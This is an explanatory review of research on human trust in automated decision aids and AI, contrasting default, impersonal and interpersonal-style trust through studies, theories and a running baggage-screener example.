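# Default, impersonal and interpersonal-style trust in automated decision aids and AI

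## Three kinds of trust and where the terms come from

An automated decision aid gives a person advice, an alert or a classification and leaves the decision to that person, who is called the operator. Examples include cockpit warnings, software that marks suspicious shadows on medical scans, and a chatbot when someone asks it whether to sign a lease. Since at least the 1980s, researchers have studied why operators accept the output of such systems, and trust has been a large part of their explanation.

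Researchers in human factors (the study of people working with machines), sociology, information systems and philosophy have described three kinds of trust separately and under different names. Default trust is the trust an operator gives a particular aid before having any experience of it. Impersonal trust is trust in an organisation, role, procedure or technical system instead of a known individual. Interpersonal-style trust is trust in a machine based on qualities people usually ascribe to one another, such as sincerity, good will or integrity. Researchers disagree about which kind is involved when an operator takes an aid's advice.

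A baggage screener is working her first shift at an airport. An aid beside the X-ray image draws a red outline around suspicious bags. After an hour, it outlines a grey suitcase. She sees nothing odd in it, but she takes it off the belt and opens it.

She may have opened the suitcase out of default trust, assuming that the aid works, as she would with any new equipment, until something goes wrong. If her trust is impersonal, she may have no opinion of the aid itself but think that the airport would not have bought it, or the regulator approved it, if it were useless. She may also develop interpersonal-style trust if the aid has a name and a friendly voice and accompanies its outlines with remarks like "I'd check this one". She may then feel that it is honest with her and wants her to do well. A supervisor watching her could not tell which kind of trust she had, because she opens the suitcase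 in each case.

### Trust, reliance, trustworthiness and calibration

Strictly speaking, the supervisor sees reliance rather than trust. Researchers still use the definition from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or another person. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an aid's output or leaving a task to it, whatever the person's attitude.

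Lee and See take this separation from a general model of behaviour by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Other factors, such as workload, lack of time and the operator's confidence in her own skill, also affect the later steps. So the screener may trust the aid and still wave the suitcase through because the queue is long. She may also open it without trusting the aid, because the rules require her to open every flagged bag.

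The main rival definition, from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. In Lee and See's account, that willingness is an intention, which comes one step after the attitude they call trust. Both definitions are still used. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), on measurement in human-AI decision-making, treats trust as an attitude, while *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), on people who turn to language models for emotional support, treats it as a willingness. The difference is easy to overlook but can affect results, because a questionnaire about willingness will pick up some of the pressures that act on intentions.

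Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a system or institution that would make trust in it warranted. The literature often blurs the distinction between trust and trustworthiness. For example, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists "perceived", "demonstrated" and "actual" trust, but only perceived trust is an attitude of the user. Demonstrated trust is how well the system achieves the required performance, and the paper equates actual trust with trustworthiness. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, separate the two more clearly. They distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust, and point out that a user can trust a model while being unable to anticipate its behaviour.

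Calibration is the match between how far an operator trusts an aid and how well the aid performs. Trust that exceeds a system's capability tends to lead to misuse, while too little trust tends to lead to disuse. Lee and See illustrate both with cases from older automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

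A single overall level of trust leaves out detail, so Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how much trust changes with differences in capability. If the airport replaces the aid with a far better one and the screener's trust barely changes, her trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. If an aid is excellent at finding knives but bad at finding explosives, a screener whose trust has high functional specificity would treat the two kinds of alert differently.

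None of these measures records what grounds the operator has for trusting the machine. A screener who trusts every machine will be well calibrated when she happens to get a good one, so good calibration on a first shift does not show that she had evidence, and default trust is not necessarily a mistake.

### What the aid does, how it works and why it exists

What could the grounds be? Lee and See sort the information that supports trust in automation under three headings.

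*Performance* is what the automation does, including its current and past reliability, predictability and ability. For the screener, this would be how often flagged bags have turned out to contain something.

*Process* is how the automation works, meaning whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. She might learn in training that the aid compares shapes and densities in the image with those of known weapons, and think this method is sensible.

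*Purpose* is why the designers developed the automation and whether the operator is using it as they intended. She has little reason for confidence in an aid built to find weapons in hand luggage if the airport now uses it to screen freight.

Lee and Neville Moray had already used these headings in 1992, and Lee and See's 2004 review compares them with fourteen earlier accounts, nearly all of them about trust between people. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's account, for example, one person trusts another for their ability, integrity and benevolence, which Lee and See match to performance, process and purpose, in that order. People also reason from one heading to another. They may take a run of good alerts as a sign of a sound method, or use a clear statement of purpose to judge what performance to expect. Trust can be quite stable when it rests on several of these grounds and fragile when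 it rests on only one.

Lee and See conclude that the three headings are levels of abstraction, not stages, and that trust can start at any of them. Trust between couples often starts with a track record and ends with something like faith, but Muir and Moray, in a 1996 experiment with a simulated process plant, found that faith mattered early. They also found that operators who read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of trust in it. Lee and See's conclusion fits the screener, who has no track record to go by on her first morning and may have been told only what the aid is for.

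Purpose is also where the person-to-person model fits worst. Lee and See note that a machine has no intentions, so its purpose is that of its designers. They add that people may still attribute intentions to automation as it grows more sophisticated and takes on human features such as speech. Trust based on purpose could therefore be impersonal (the operator believes the manufacturer and the airport want weapons found) or interpersonal-style (the operator believes the aid means well). Lee and See's scheme puts both in one category, and much of the later disagreement is about which kind operators have.

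Researchers still apply the scheme to conversational AI, with reservations. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) restates it as what, how and why, but argues that research on trust in automation explains only part of the variation in how people respond to chatbots, because it leaves out the two-way dynamics of conversation.

### When, in whom, and in what manner

A single act of trust can be default, impersonal and interpersonal-style at once, because the terms describe different features of it. "Default" describes when an operator gives trust, "impersonal" describes to whom or what, and "interpersonal-style" describes how. For example, the screener may trust the aid on her first morning, partly because the regulator approved it, and in a warm, rather personal way because of its voice.

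Each term has a different opposite. Default trust contrasts with learned trust, which rests on what the operator knows or has seen of the particular system. Impersonal trust contrasts with trust in a known individual, and interpersonal-style trust contrasts with treating the aid purely as an instrument that works or fails. An experiment showing that operators trust an aid before they have evidence therefore does not show whether they trust the device, its maker or their employer. The three kinds of trust conflict only when someone claims that one of them, rather than the others, explains why operators trust an aid.

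"To whom or to what" also needs care, because a technical system and the organisation behind it both count as impersonal objects of trust. In *Trusting me, Trusting you*, Distel, Engelke and Querfurth (2021) use Söllner and colleagues' list of four things a user of technology may trust: other users, the service provider, the internet and the information system itself. The paper counts only the last two as trust in technology. The division is also useful at the checkpoint, where an experienced screener might think highly of the manufacturer but not trust the unit on lane four.

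These three terms come from separate literatures and are not a standard taxonomy, and other authors divide trust differently. Human-factors researchers commonly speak of dispositional, situational and learned trust. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* distinguishes initial from experience-based trust, which are close to default and learned trust respectively. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of decision-making in national security, uses "trust" only for an active choice to trust someone. It uses "confidence" for what derives from social expectations about norms and laws, which is close to impersonal trust. *Trust in foundation models and GenAI* (2025) also has three types, but it separates them by which component of the modelling process the user trusts.

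### McKnight and Chervany's typology

The most similar division comes from two business-school researchers, McKnight and Chervany, who were trying to clear up the same kind of confusion. *The Meanings of Trust* (1996) compared sixty articles and books that defined trust. Thirty-six of them placed trust in more than one conceptual category, such as belief and behaviour. Sociologists tended to see trust as a social structure, some psychologists as a personal attribute, and economists as a rational choice. McKnight and Chervany grouped the definitions under three main headings, which they called impersonal or structural, dispositional, and personal or interpersonal.

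In *What is Trust?* (2000) they turned the headings into a model with measurable parts.

*Disposition to trust* is a general tendency to be willing to depend on others. It may come from faith in humanity, the assumption that people are usually well-meaning, or from a trusting stance, a policy of treating people as reliable whatever one thinks of them. One employee told McKnight and Chervany that she trusted her new manager, whom she had never met, because she always trusted new people until they gave her a reason not to. McKnight and Chervany expect disposition to have a major effect on behaviour only when both the other person and the situation are unfamiliar.

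*Institution-based trust* is the belief that the conditions in place make a good outcome likely. It consists of structural assurance, which comes from things like contracts, regulations, guarantees and legal recourse, and situational normality, the sense that everything is in its proper order.

The remaining parts concern a specific other party. *Trusting beliefs* are beliefs in that party's competence, benevolence, integrity or predictability, and *trusting intention* is the willingness to depend on them. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, groups these two as interpersonal trust and applies the whole model to artificial agents. Disposition becomes a tendency to depend on such agents in general, and institution-based trust becomes a belief that suitable regulations exist. McKnight and Chervany had themselves allowed for "thing-trusting" but warned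 that some beliefs transfer badly. For example, one can believe that the economy is predictable, but it is hard to imagine the economy having integrity.

The terms map onto one another only roughly:

| Kind of trust | Question it answers | Nearest term in McKnight and Chervany | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | When does the operator give trust? | Disposition to trust | Disposition is one cause of default trust among several |
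| Impersonal | To whom or to what? | Institution-based trust | Impersonal trust can also go to the technical system itself |
| Interpersonal-style | In what manner? | Trusting beliefs about benevolence and integrity | Beliefs about competence and predictability need no person-like qualities |

The first row is the most likely to mislead, because a disposition is a lasting trait of the operator, while default trust is an attitude toward one aid at one time. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) measured both. Participants answered a questionnaire on their propensity to trust automation, then estimated an AI's accuracy from 0 to 100 before receiving any feedback. With other traits held constant, each extra point on the five-point propensity scale was associated with an estimate about seven points higher. Participants who knew more about AI also gave higher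 estimates, so even judgements made before any experience of the system drew partly on knowledge from elsewhere. Institutions can also set the starting level of trust, which is then both default and impersonal. Lee and See observe that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role.

In the second row, trusting an institution differs from trusting something else because of it. The screener might believe that the regulator is competent, or that the aid is accurate because the regulator tested it. McKnight and Chervany's term covers the assurance that institutions provide, but it doesn't specify whether the resulting trust is in the regulator or in the aid.

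The third row shows that the vocabulary draws heavily on relations between people. In the 65 works behind the 2000 paper, McKnight and Chervany counted 98 mentions of characteristics that make someone trusted, including 38 of benevolence, 26 of integrity, 20 of competence and 6 of predictability. Benevolence and integrity, which make up about two thirds of the mentions, are qualities that a red outline on a screen does not obviously have.

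### Two meanings of "human-AI trust"

The newer phrase "human-AI trust" is also used inconsistently. Many authors use it for any trust that people have in AI. Jacovi and colleagues define AI, for their purposes, as automation to which the user attributes intent, so human-AI trust becomes a sub-case of trust in automation. By this definition, the screener's trust in a talking aid might count as human-AI trust, but her trust in a bare red outline would not, even if the underlying software were identical. Their model starts from interpersonal trust but does not equate human-AI trust with it. In the model, human-AI trust depends on the user being vulnerable to the AI's actions and expecting it to keep to some explicit or implicit contract, such as being correct on a certain kind of image.

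*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) uses the two meanings within a few paragraphs of each other in its introduction. It first contrasts trust in AI with interpersonal trust, saying that trust in AI rests on expectations of consistent performance. It then argues that this view is too narrow for large language models, whose conversational abilities trigger interpersonal trust dynamics. Both claims may be true, of different systems or different users. It is clearer to use "trust in AI" for the wide sense and "interpersonal-style trust" for trust that resembles trust in a person.

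Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, use the phrase in its wide sense and compare research on trust between people, trust in automation and trust in AI. They define automation as systems that do repetitive tasks by fixed rules or human commands, and AI as systems that can handle uncertainty and new situations. They find that intention is central to interpersonal trust and that competence matters most in trust in automation, while research on trust in AI deals with both. From this they infer that people see AI as having both human-like and machine-like characteristics. For example, passengers may accept that a self-driving car drives well and still distrust it, because they suspect that it would put its own preservation first in an emergency.

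The comparison is better evidence of what researchers have looked for than of what operators think, since researchers who ask people about an AI's intentions will report findings about intentions. Li and colleagues also use "intention" to cover more than person-like qualities. They count fairness and privacy protection as signs of warmth, their term for perceived good intentions, but a passenger who worries about what happens to the scan of her suitcase is probably worried about the airport rather than the AI. Li and colleagues also treat institutions separately, as safeguards. They cite a survey in which only 19 to 21 per cent of Australians thought current safety measures were adequate for AI, and people's views of those safeguards strongly predicted their trust in it.

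## The view that trust starts as a default and is revised by experience

When an automated aid outlines a possible threat in red, a baggage screener has to judge how likely the outline is to be right. Many human-factors researchers therefore treat trust in an aid as one attitude, which starts at some level before the operator has used the aid and rises or falls as she sees how it performs. A lifelong fondness for gadgets, a colleague's recommendation and a week of good alerts are different reasons for trust, but they can all raise the same expectation that the next outline will be right.

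The main attraction of this view is that a single theory covers the whole course of an operator's trust. The weight shifts gradually from default trust to learned trust as observations accumulate, so there is no need to identify the moment when one ends and the other begins. The view can also account for institutions, since a regulator's approval is one more reason to start with high trust. And it can be tested, because it implies that operators who start with very different levels of trust should grow more alike if they watch the same aid for long enough.

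### Hoff and Bashir's three layers

Hoff and Bashir (2015) give the best-known version of this view in *Trust in automation: Integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust*. They reviewed 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013, which contained 127 studies of people using an automated system to achieve a goal. The review period ended well before today's chatbots appeared. Hoff and Bashir sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers.

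*Dispositional trust* is the operator's lasting tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. It varies with culture, age, gender and personality. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) cites studies in which Mexican citizens were more likely than Americans to trust automated decision aids, and in which a picture of a human expert on the screen had less effect on older adults.

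*Situational trust* depends on current circumstances, such as workload, risk, and the operator's mood and confidence in her own skill. Hobbs and Li give the example of an operator who relies more on automation when she has too much to do, but her trust may not have changed.

Hoff and Bashir divide *learned trust* into two parts. Initial learned trust rests on things like the system's reputation and the user's experience of similar systems, while dynamic learned trust changes as the user works with the system.

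The layers influence one another. On her first morning, the screener's disposition, the length of the queue and what she has heard about the aid together set her level of trust, which influences how many flagged bags she opens. Opening a bag shows her whether the aid was right. What she finds changes her dynamic learned trust, which influences what she does with the next bag. Jin, Xiao and Hyde (2026) allow in *Remotely seeing is believing* that experience may even change a person's disposition over many years. Trust can also change during a single automated drive, as Kraus et al. (2019) found in *The more you know* by measuring it repeatedly in two driving-simulator experiments.

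Default trust spans these layers of Hoff and Bashir's scheme. It includes disposition, the situation on the first day and initial learned trust, which is not learned by using the aid.

### Three things called default trust

Trust by default can mean a lasting propensity to trust, a first impression or an absence of doubt, and evidence affects each of these differently.

Hoff and Bashir call a person's propensity to trust machines dispositional trust, and one bad experience with one aid is unlikely to change it. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, but some of these measure something else. Pearson et al. (2016), who compared trust in human and automated sources of information, used a scale about belief in human goodness, which measures a tendency to trust people.

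People form a first impression of a particular aid from hearsay and appearance, and a description can be enough. In *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building*, researchers showed each of 163 people one of four videos about a hypothetical drone system. One video was a control, and the others added information about the system's performance, its process or both. The viewers had only a description to go on, so any trust they reported was a first impression, influenced by their disposition.

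Jin and colleagues showed about 80 people videos of machines such as self-driving cars performing well or badly. The viewers' trust shifted even though they never encountered the machines in person. The viewers could see one another's reactions, so the shift may partly reflect what the rest of the audience thought. General messages about a technology can have similar effects. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), short videos changed what people believed about language models. In a follow-up with 604 people, the videos also had some effect on how much viewers relied on the models' answers to factual questions.

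A first impression of an aid is an opinion, even if it has little basis, but an operator who simply has no doubts may have no opinion at all, because it never occurs to them to ask whether the aid is right. The communication researcher Timothy Levine describes this state in conversation between people in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*. He argues that people believe what others tell them, without considering that perhaps they shouldn't, unless something triggers suspicion. He originally meant to call it truth-bias theory, but changed the name partly because he had come to see the habit as useful, since most people are honest most of the time and communication could not work if listeners had to vet every sentence.

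Levine reports in *When to believe lies* that, across hundreds of experiments, people distinguished truths from lies with an average accuracy of 54 per cent, when guessing would give 50. They also believed more often than they doubted, even after a warning that some speakers might be lying. These experiments measure a bias toward belief, which is not quite the same as trusting by default, because participants who are looking for lies are already considering whether to trust the speaker. Research on decision aids has the same difficulty, since asking operators to rate an aid's accuracy from 0 to 100 raises a question they may never have considered.

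In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) extends the theory to AI, beginning with students who used references that an AI had made up. A made-up reference looks like a real one, and the software has no obvious motive to deceive, so nothing prompts the student to check it. The theory probably applies better to a chatbot's sentences than to a red outline on a screen, because Levine built it to explain how people treat messages.

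Philosophers use "default" in related but different ways. Ess (2020), in *Trust and Information and Communication Technologies*, credits Annette Baier with the idea that trust is a default starting point for human beings, as in a small child's trust in its family. Baier was writing about trust between people, and thought people can rely on a machine but not trust it. Margaret Urban Walker's "default trust", from *Moral Repair* (2006), is also about people. The chapter *Trust in Future IT Environments* quotes her definition of it as a "practical outlook of ease, comfort, or complacency" that relies on others to behave at least tolerably. But Walker ties this outlook to communities and places where people know what is normal and whom to trust. Newcomers don't know that yet, so default trust in her sense usually takes some experience to acquire. Her account therefore gives little support to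 the claim that operators trust machines they have never used.

Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* does not restrict trust to people. In his sense, a climber trusts a rope when she relies on it and puts the question of its reliability out of her mind. This attitude comes in degrees, and she may reach it after careful thought. A screener who has seen ten thousand good alerts could therefore trust the alerts in this way as much as a beginner does, but only the beginner's trust would be a default.

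### A worked example

Suppose two operators start work with the same aid. One is trusting and expects it to be right 80 per cent of the time, while the other is undecided and expects 50 per cent. A simple way to represent their expectations is the Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which treats an operator as if she had already seen the aid give *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones. The accuracy she expects from the aid is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The trusting operator starts with Beta(8, 2) and the undecided operator with Beta(5, 5). Each right answer then adds one to *a*, and each wrong answer adds one to *b*.

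| Answers seen | Trusting operator expects | Undecided operator expects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8/10 = 0.80 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 14 right out of 20 | 22/30 = 0.73 | 19/30 = 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 70 right out of 100 | 78/110 = 0.71 | 75/110 = 0.68 | 0.03 |

The aid is right 70 per cent of the time, and the operators' levels of trust approach that figure from opposite sides. After *n* answers the gap between them is 3/(10 + *n*), regardless of how many answers were right. This is the simplest form of the prediction that operators grow more alike.

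The sum of *a* and *b* represents how firmly an operator holds her belief. An operator with Beta(80, 20) also expects 80 per cent accuracy, but after the aid gets 14 out of 20 answers right, she would still expect 78 per cent. A single rating of an aid's accuracy therefore doesn't show how long the operator's trust will last.

A wrong answer can also have a larger effect than a right one. Starting at 0.80, the trusting operator moves to 0.82 after one right answer but to 0.73 after one wrong answer, about four times as far. So an unequal effect of failures and successes, which researchers have discussed since Muir and Moray's experiments, does not by itself show that operators are updating badly.

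### How people revise their beliefs

People revise their beliefs in roughly this way, but more slowly. For *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 American adults work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI was scripted to be right 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the time on the three tasks. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

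Before each task, participants also said what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right and what they would believe if it was wrong. These two estimates show how firmly someone holds a belief. The trusting operator with Beta(8, 2) would give about 82 and 73 per cent, while someone with Beta(80, 20) would give about 80 and 79. The researchers used the estimates to calculate how far each participant's belief should move after each round. In the main analysis, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have (a coefficient of 0.52, with a standard error of 0.06, where 1 would match Bayes' rule). If the two operators in the table each took half the correct step every time, the gap between them would be about 0.17 after 20 answers and 0.09 after 100. The gap would still shrink, but their starting points would matter for much longer than if they followed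 Bayes' rule.

Starting points also varied with propensity to trust automation. The earlier figure of about seven points of expected accuracy for each point on the five-point propensity scale is adjusted for knowledge of AI and need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking). The exact estimate is 7.29 (standard error 1.47), or 8.43 (standard error 1.44) without adjustment. If the relationship is a straight line, the unadjusted estimate implies that people at the two ends of the scale differ by about 34 points, slightly more than the two operators in the example.

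These coefficients come from 720 estimates, three from each participant. Participants made only the first estimate before any experience of the AI. They made the other two after ten or twenty rounds with the same AI on different work, so the result concerns expectations about a new task as well as trust in a new aid. A participant who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher (coefficient 0.296, standard error 0.043). Biswas and colleagues treat no carry-over as the rational standard, which seems too strict, because watching an assistant fail at grammar provides at least weak evidence about its travel planning.

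Merritt and Ilgen, in *Not All Trust Is Created Equal* (2008), had already separated dispositional trust, which people start with, from history-based trust, which comes from experience with the machine. In a task much like the screener's, 255 students looked for weapons in X-ray images of luggage with the help of an automated aid and answered the same six questions about trust at different times. Their answers reflected the two kinds of trust, which were related differently to other variables. The students' perceptions of the aid also explained 52 per cent of the variance in trust beyond what its actual characteristics explained. Two people can therefore watch the same aid and effectively count different numbers of right answers, which the table does not allow for.

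Another of their results is harder to fit into the simple model. Students with a high propensity to trust machines ended up trusting the aid more than the others did when it performed well, but less when it performed poorly. The Beta example can't produce this reversal, because the operator who starts with more trust always keeps more trust if both hold their beliefs equally firmly and see the same answers. The order can reverse if trusting people hold their beliefs less firmly, or if they expect machines to be nearly perfect and treat any error as a sign that something is badly wrong. Researchers call this expectation the perfect automation schema.

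### When the operator never checks

This revision happens only if the operator finds out whether the aid was right. An operator who never checks the answers has nothing to add to *a* or *b*. After 100 unchecked answers, the trusting operator still expects 80 per cent accuracy and the undecided one 50 per cent. Trust can even rise without evidence if an operator counts every answer that causes no visible trouble as correct. Twenty such answers would raise the trusting operator's expected accuracy to 28/30, or 0.93, however bad the aid was.

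Many operators get feedback on only some of an aid's errors. A baggage screener learns about false alarms, because she opens the bag and finds nothing, but she normally doesn't find out when the aid misses a knife. She may end up with well-founded trust in the aid's alerts but only an untested default trust in it when it gives no alert.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how feedback affects trust in a conversational AI. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model and could change their answers. The researchers told some models to always argue for the right answer (the helpful models) and others to always argue for the wrong one (the unhelpful models). When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, helpful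 models persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and unhelpful ones 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 per cent for helpful models and 48 per cent for unhelpful ones. Reliance tended to be high from the start and fell only when participants saw evidence of errors, as the default view would predict.

The questions were deliberately hard. In a preliminary test, students got 47 per cent of these two-option questions right, so participants could seldom catch a mistake from their own knowledge. An experienced professional would have a better chance of catching one, at least in her own field.

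People can often check an aid's answers, but whether they do may depend on how much they already trust it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. A web search was one click away, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The decision to check depended mainly on participants' existing views, including their trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer, so some checked whatever the chatbot said and others never felt the need. If this is general, default trust is partly shielded from revision, because the people who trust most collect the least evidence. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so checking or not checking may have influenced the ratings.

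An operator who keeps accepting wrong answers might have a high expectation of the aid's accuracy that no evidence has yet lowered, or she might never have thought about its accuracy, and her behaviour would look the same in both cases. Levine and Street (2024), in *Lie–truth judgments*, describe a similar problem in research on lying. They compare truth-default theory with a Bayesian account of how people weigh the available information, and find that the two make many of the same predictions about behaviour despite proposing very different processes. The feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments doesn't show which account is right for AI, because news of an error is both evidence against the model and a reason to start doubting it.

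### Does one scale hide what is being trusted?

The main objection to the default view is that a single scale of trust hides differences in what people are trusting. Two screeners who both expect the aid to be right 70 per cent of the time would get the same score, even if one has used it for a month and the other knows only that the regulator approved it. If a newspaper then revealed that the regulator never ran its tests, the second screener would have a strong reason to reconsider her trust, while the first would have hardly any.

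Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, also point out that layered models address a technology's domain, such as transport or consumer goods, only implicitly and mostly discuss variations within one domain. *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building* suggests that separate perceptions of ability, integrity and benevolence may explain changes in trust better than one overall measure. The layers can also blur differences. Jin and colleagues match McKnight's institution-based trust to situational trust, which puts the belief that a regulator did its job in the same layer as circumstances such as a long queue.

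Defenders of the layered model have a good reply to part of this. The model is meant to describe where trust comes from as well as how much there is. It also allows the two screeners to react differently, because the newcomer's trust is nearly all initial learned trust and the newspaper story is evidence against that kind of trust. An operator can also have more than one expectation of the same aid. The screener could have one for knives and another for explosives, which would give her trust the functional specificity that Lee and See describe. Biswas and colleagues found modest carry-over, which suggests that people do something like this, with expectations that are linked but not identical.

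The reply works less well when the operator's worry is about good faith. Suppose the screener learns that the airport asked the manufacturer to make the aid flag fewer bags at busy times, to keep queues short. Her count of right and wrong alerts hasn't changed, but she may still stop trusting the aid because she no longer thinks the people behind it want what she wants. A modeller could add a separate estimate of those people's honesty, but then trust in the aid would no longer be a single attitude that starts at some level and changes with the aid's record.

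## The view that trust in an aid is trust in the people and institutions behind it

If a screener stops trusting an aid because the airport asked for fewer alerts at busy times, part of her trust was in the airport. Several sociologists and philosophers have built accounts of trust around cases like this. Applied to decision aids, these accounts hold that an operator's trust in an aid is really trust in the engineers who designed it, the regulator that approved it and the managers who installed it. She has probably met none of them, so her trust is impersonal.

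This view combines a psychological claim with a conceptual one. The psychological claim is that operators accept an alert because they have confidence in the institutions behind it. The conceptual claim is that a machine is the wrong sort of thing to trust, so anyone who trusts an aid must be trusting people, even if she thinks otherwise. Sociologists have mostly argued for something like the psychological claim, and philosophers for the conceptual one.

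### From trust in people to trust in systems

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann asked which social mechanisms produce trust when disappointment is always possible. Lewis and Weigert (1985) explain in *Trust as a Social Reality* that his answer starts from the complexity of the future. People can't plan for every possible future, and they don't have time to work out which ones are likely. When they trust, they act as if some of the bad ones won't happen, which simplifies the problem faster than prediction could.

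In a small community, people trust those they know, and an emotional bond protects this personal trust because a betrayal would hurt both sides. In a large modern society, people often deal with strangers and depend more on what Luhmann called system trust, or trust in sanctions and safeguards, especially legal ones. Lewis and Weigert give the example of someone who buys an appliance from a shop assistant she has never met, because his company offers a warranty.

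System trust involves much less emotion than personal trust. According to Luhmann, it depends on whether "everything seems in proper order". He adds that people trust partly because they assume that others do too. For example, a new screener sees experienced colleagues open flagged bags without hesitation and takes this as a sign that someone has checked the aid. Her colleagues may have reasoned the same way about one another, so the aid could seem in order to everyone at the checkpoint even if nobody ever tested it.

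The sociologist Lynne Zucker traced this shift in the United States from 1840 to 1920 in *Production of Trust* (1986). She distinguished trust based on past dealings (process-based), on a shared background such as family or ethnicity (characteristic-based), and on formal arrangements such as credentials and certification (institution-based). According to *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (Shapiro, 1987), Zucker attributed the decline of process-based trust to immigration, internal migration, long-distance trade and the rapid turnover of firms. Markets developed for the production of trust, and the maker of a screening aid takes part in such a market when it pays a laboratory to certify its product.

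### Do people trust the experts or the expertise?

Giddens (1990), in *The Consequences of Modernity*, seems at first to support the idea that trust in technology is trust in people. He writes about "expert systems", meaning bodies of technical and professional expertise that organise everyday surroundings, not the computer programs of the same name. He gives the example of going upstairs at home without fear, although he knows very little about how the architect and builder kept the house from falling down.

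But Giddens says that his faith is less in the architect and builder than in the knowledge they apply. He makes a similar point about money, which people trust as such, and not mainly because of the individuals they trade with. His definition of trust therefore includes both faith in another person's honour or love and faith in the correctness of technical principles. A screener who believes that computers are good at recognising shapes could have the second kind of faith in the aid without thinking about its designers. On this account, her trust would be impersonal, but she would be trusting a body of knowledge.

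Giddens thinks this faith comes partly from school, where science lessons start with what seems beyond doubt and teach a general respect for technical knowledge. It also comes from finding that expert systems usually work, and from knowing that official bodies license machines and oversee aircraft manufacturers. School lessons might explain why someone trusts technology in general, but they are no reason to trust one screening aid more than another.

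People still meet individuals who represent these systems, at what Giddens calls access points. Airline passengers know their safety depends on engineering and air traffic control, but he suspects the cabin crew's calm reassures them as much as any accident statistics. The screener's access points might be the trainer who introduces the aid and the technician who comes when it freezes. If the technician shrugs and restarts it for the third time that week, the screener may trust the aid less even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

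Giddens also disagrees with Luhmann about whether an operator like the screener is trusting. In Luhmann's later terminology, a person trusts only if she is aware of alternatives and chooses one despite the risk, as the buyer of a used car does, who partly blames herself if the car breaks down. Someone who never considers alternatives has confidence, and blames others when things go wrong. By this test, a screener who simply uses the equipment on her lane has confidence, while someone who asks a chatbot about a lease instead of paying a lawyer shows trust.

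Giddens replies that trust is a kind of confidence and usually a continuous state. Still, Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence may matter for experiments. Many studies ask participants to decide repeatedly whether to accept an aid's advice. This reminds them that they can reject it, and so may produce trust in Luhmann's sense, whereas using the aid on a normal working day would produce only confidence.

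### Who guards the guardians?

Shapiro gives the most detailed account of how impersonal trust works and how it fails. She treats trust as a social relationship rather than an attitude. A *principal* gives an *agent* resources, authority or responsibility to act on the principal's behalf, in return for an uncertain future benefit, as a patient does with her surgeon or a saver with her pension fund.

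A principal who knows her agent can choose him for his record, watch what he does and punish him if he cheats. Impersonal trust arises when these controls are missing, because the agents are faceless and interchangeable and the principal can't direct them or judge their work. Shapiro regards impersonality as a matter of degree. The screener can't inspect the aid's software, has no contract with its maker and seldom learns what the aid has missed. The airport can run trials, write penalties into the contract and buy from someone else next time, so its trust in the maker is less impersonal than the screener's.

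People in the screener's position depend on what Shapiro calls the guardians of trust. Some set procedural rules, such as a duty to disclose conflicts of interest. Organisations divide tasks so that no single employee can hide a fraud. Licensing bodies decide who may enter a trade, inspectors check those already in it, and insurers pay when the other safeguards fail. A screening aid might have a testing standard, a certificate, an internal audit and liability insurance behind it.

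These guardians are also agents whom the public has to trust. They know more than the people they protect, work out of sight, and have discretion they can sell. Shapiro's examples come mostly from finance. An accounting firm may get half or more of its revenue from one client, and an honest but unfavorable report usually ends that relationship. Some swindlers seek inspection, hoping for an incompetent or corrupt inspector, because passing helps them sell. Society responds by appointing more guardians to watch the first ones, but the public has to trust each new level too, and Shapiro concludes that trust is what guards the guardians.

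The guardians can still be useful despite this regress. Suppose a certifier wrongly passes one in five faulty aids, and an auditor who retests the certified aids also passes one in five of the faulty ones. If their mistakes are independent, only one faulty aid in 25 gets through both checks. But if the auditor reuses the certifier's test bags, the faulty aids that passed the first time will pass again, so one in five still gets through. Shapiro observes more generally that overlapping safeguards sometimes catch one another's failures and sometimes fail in a chain.

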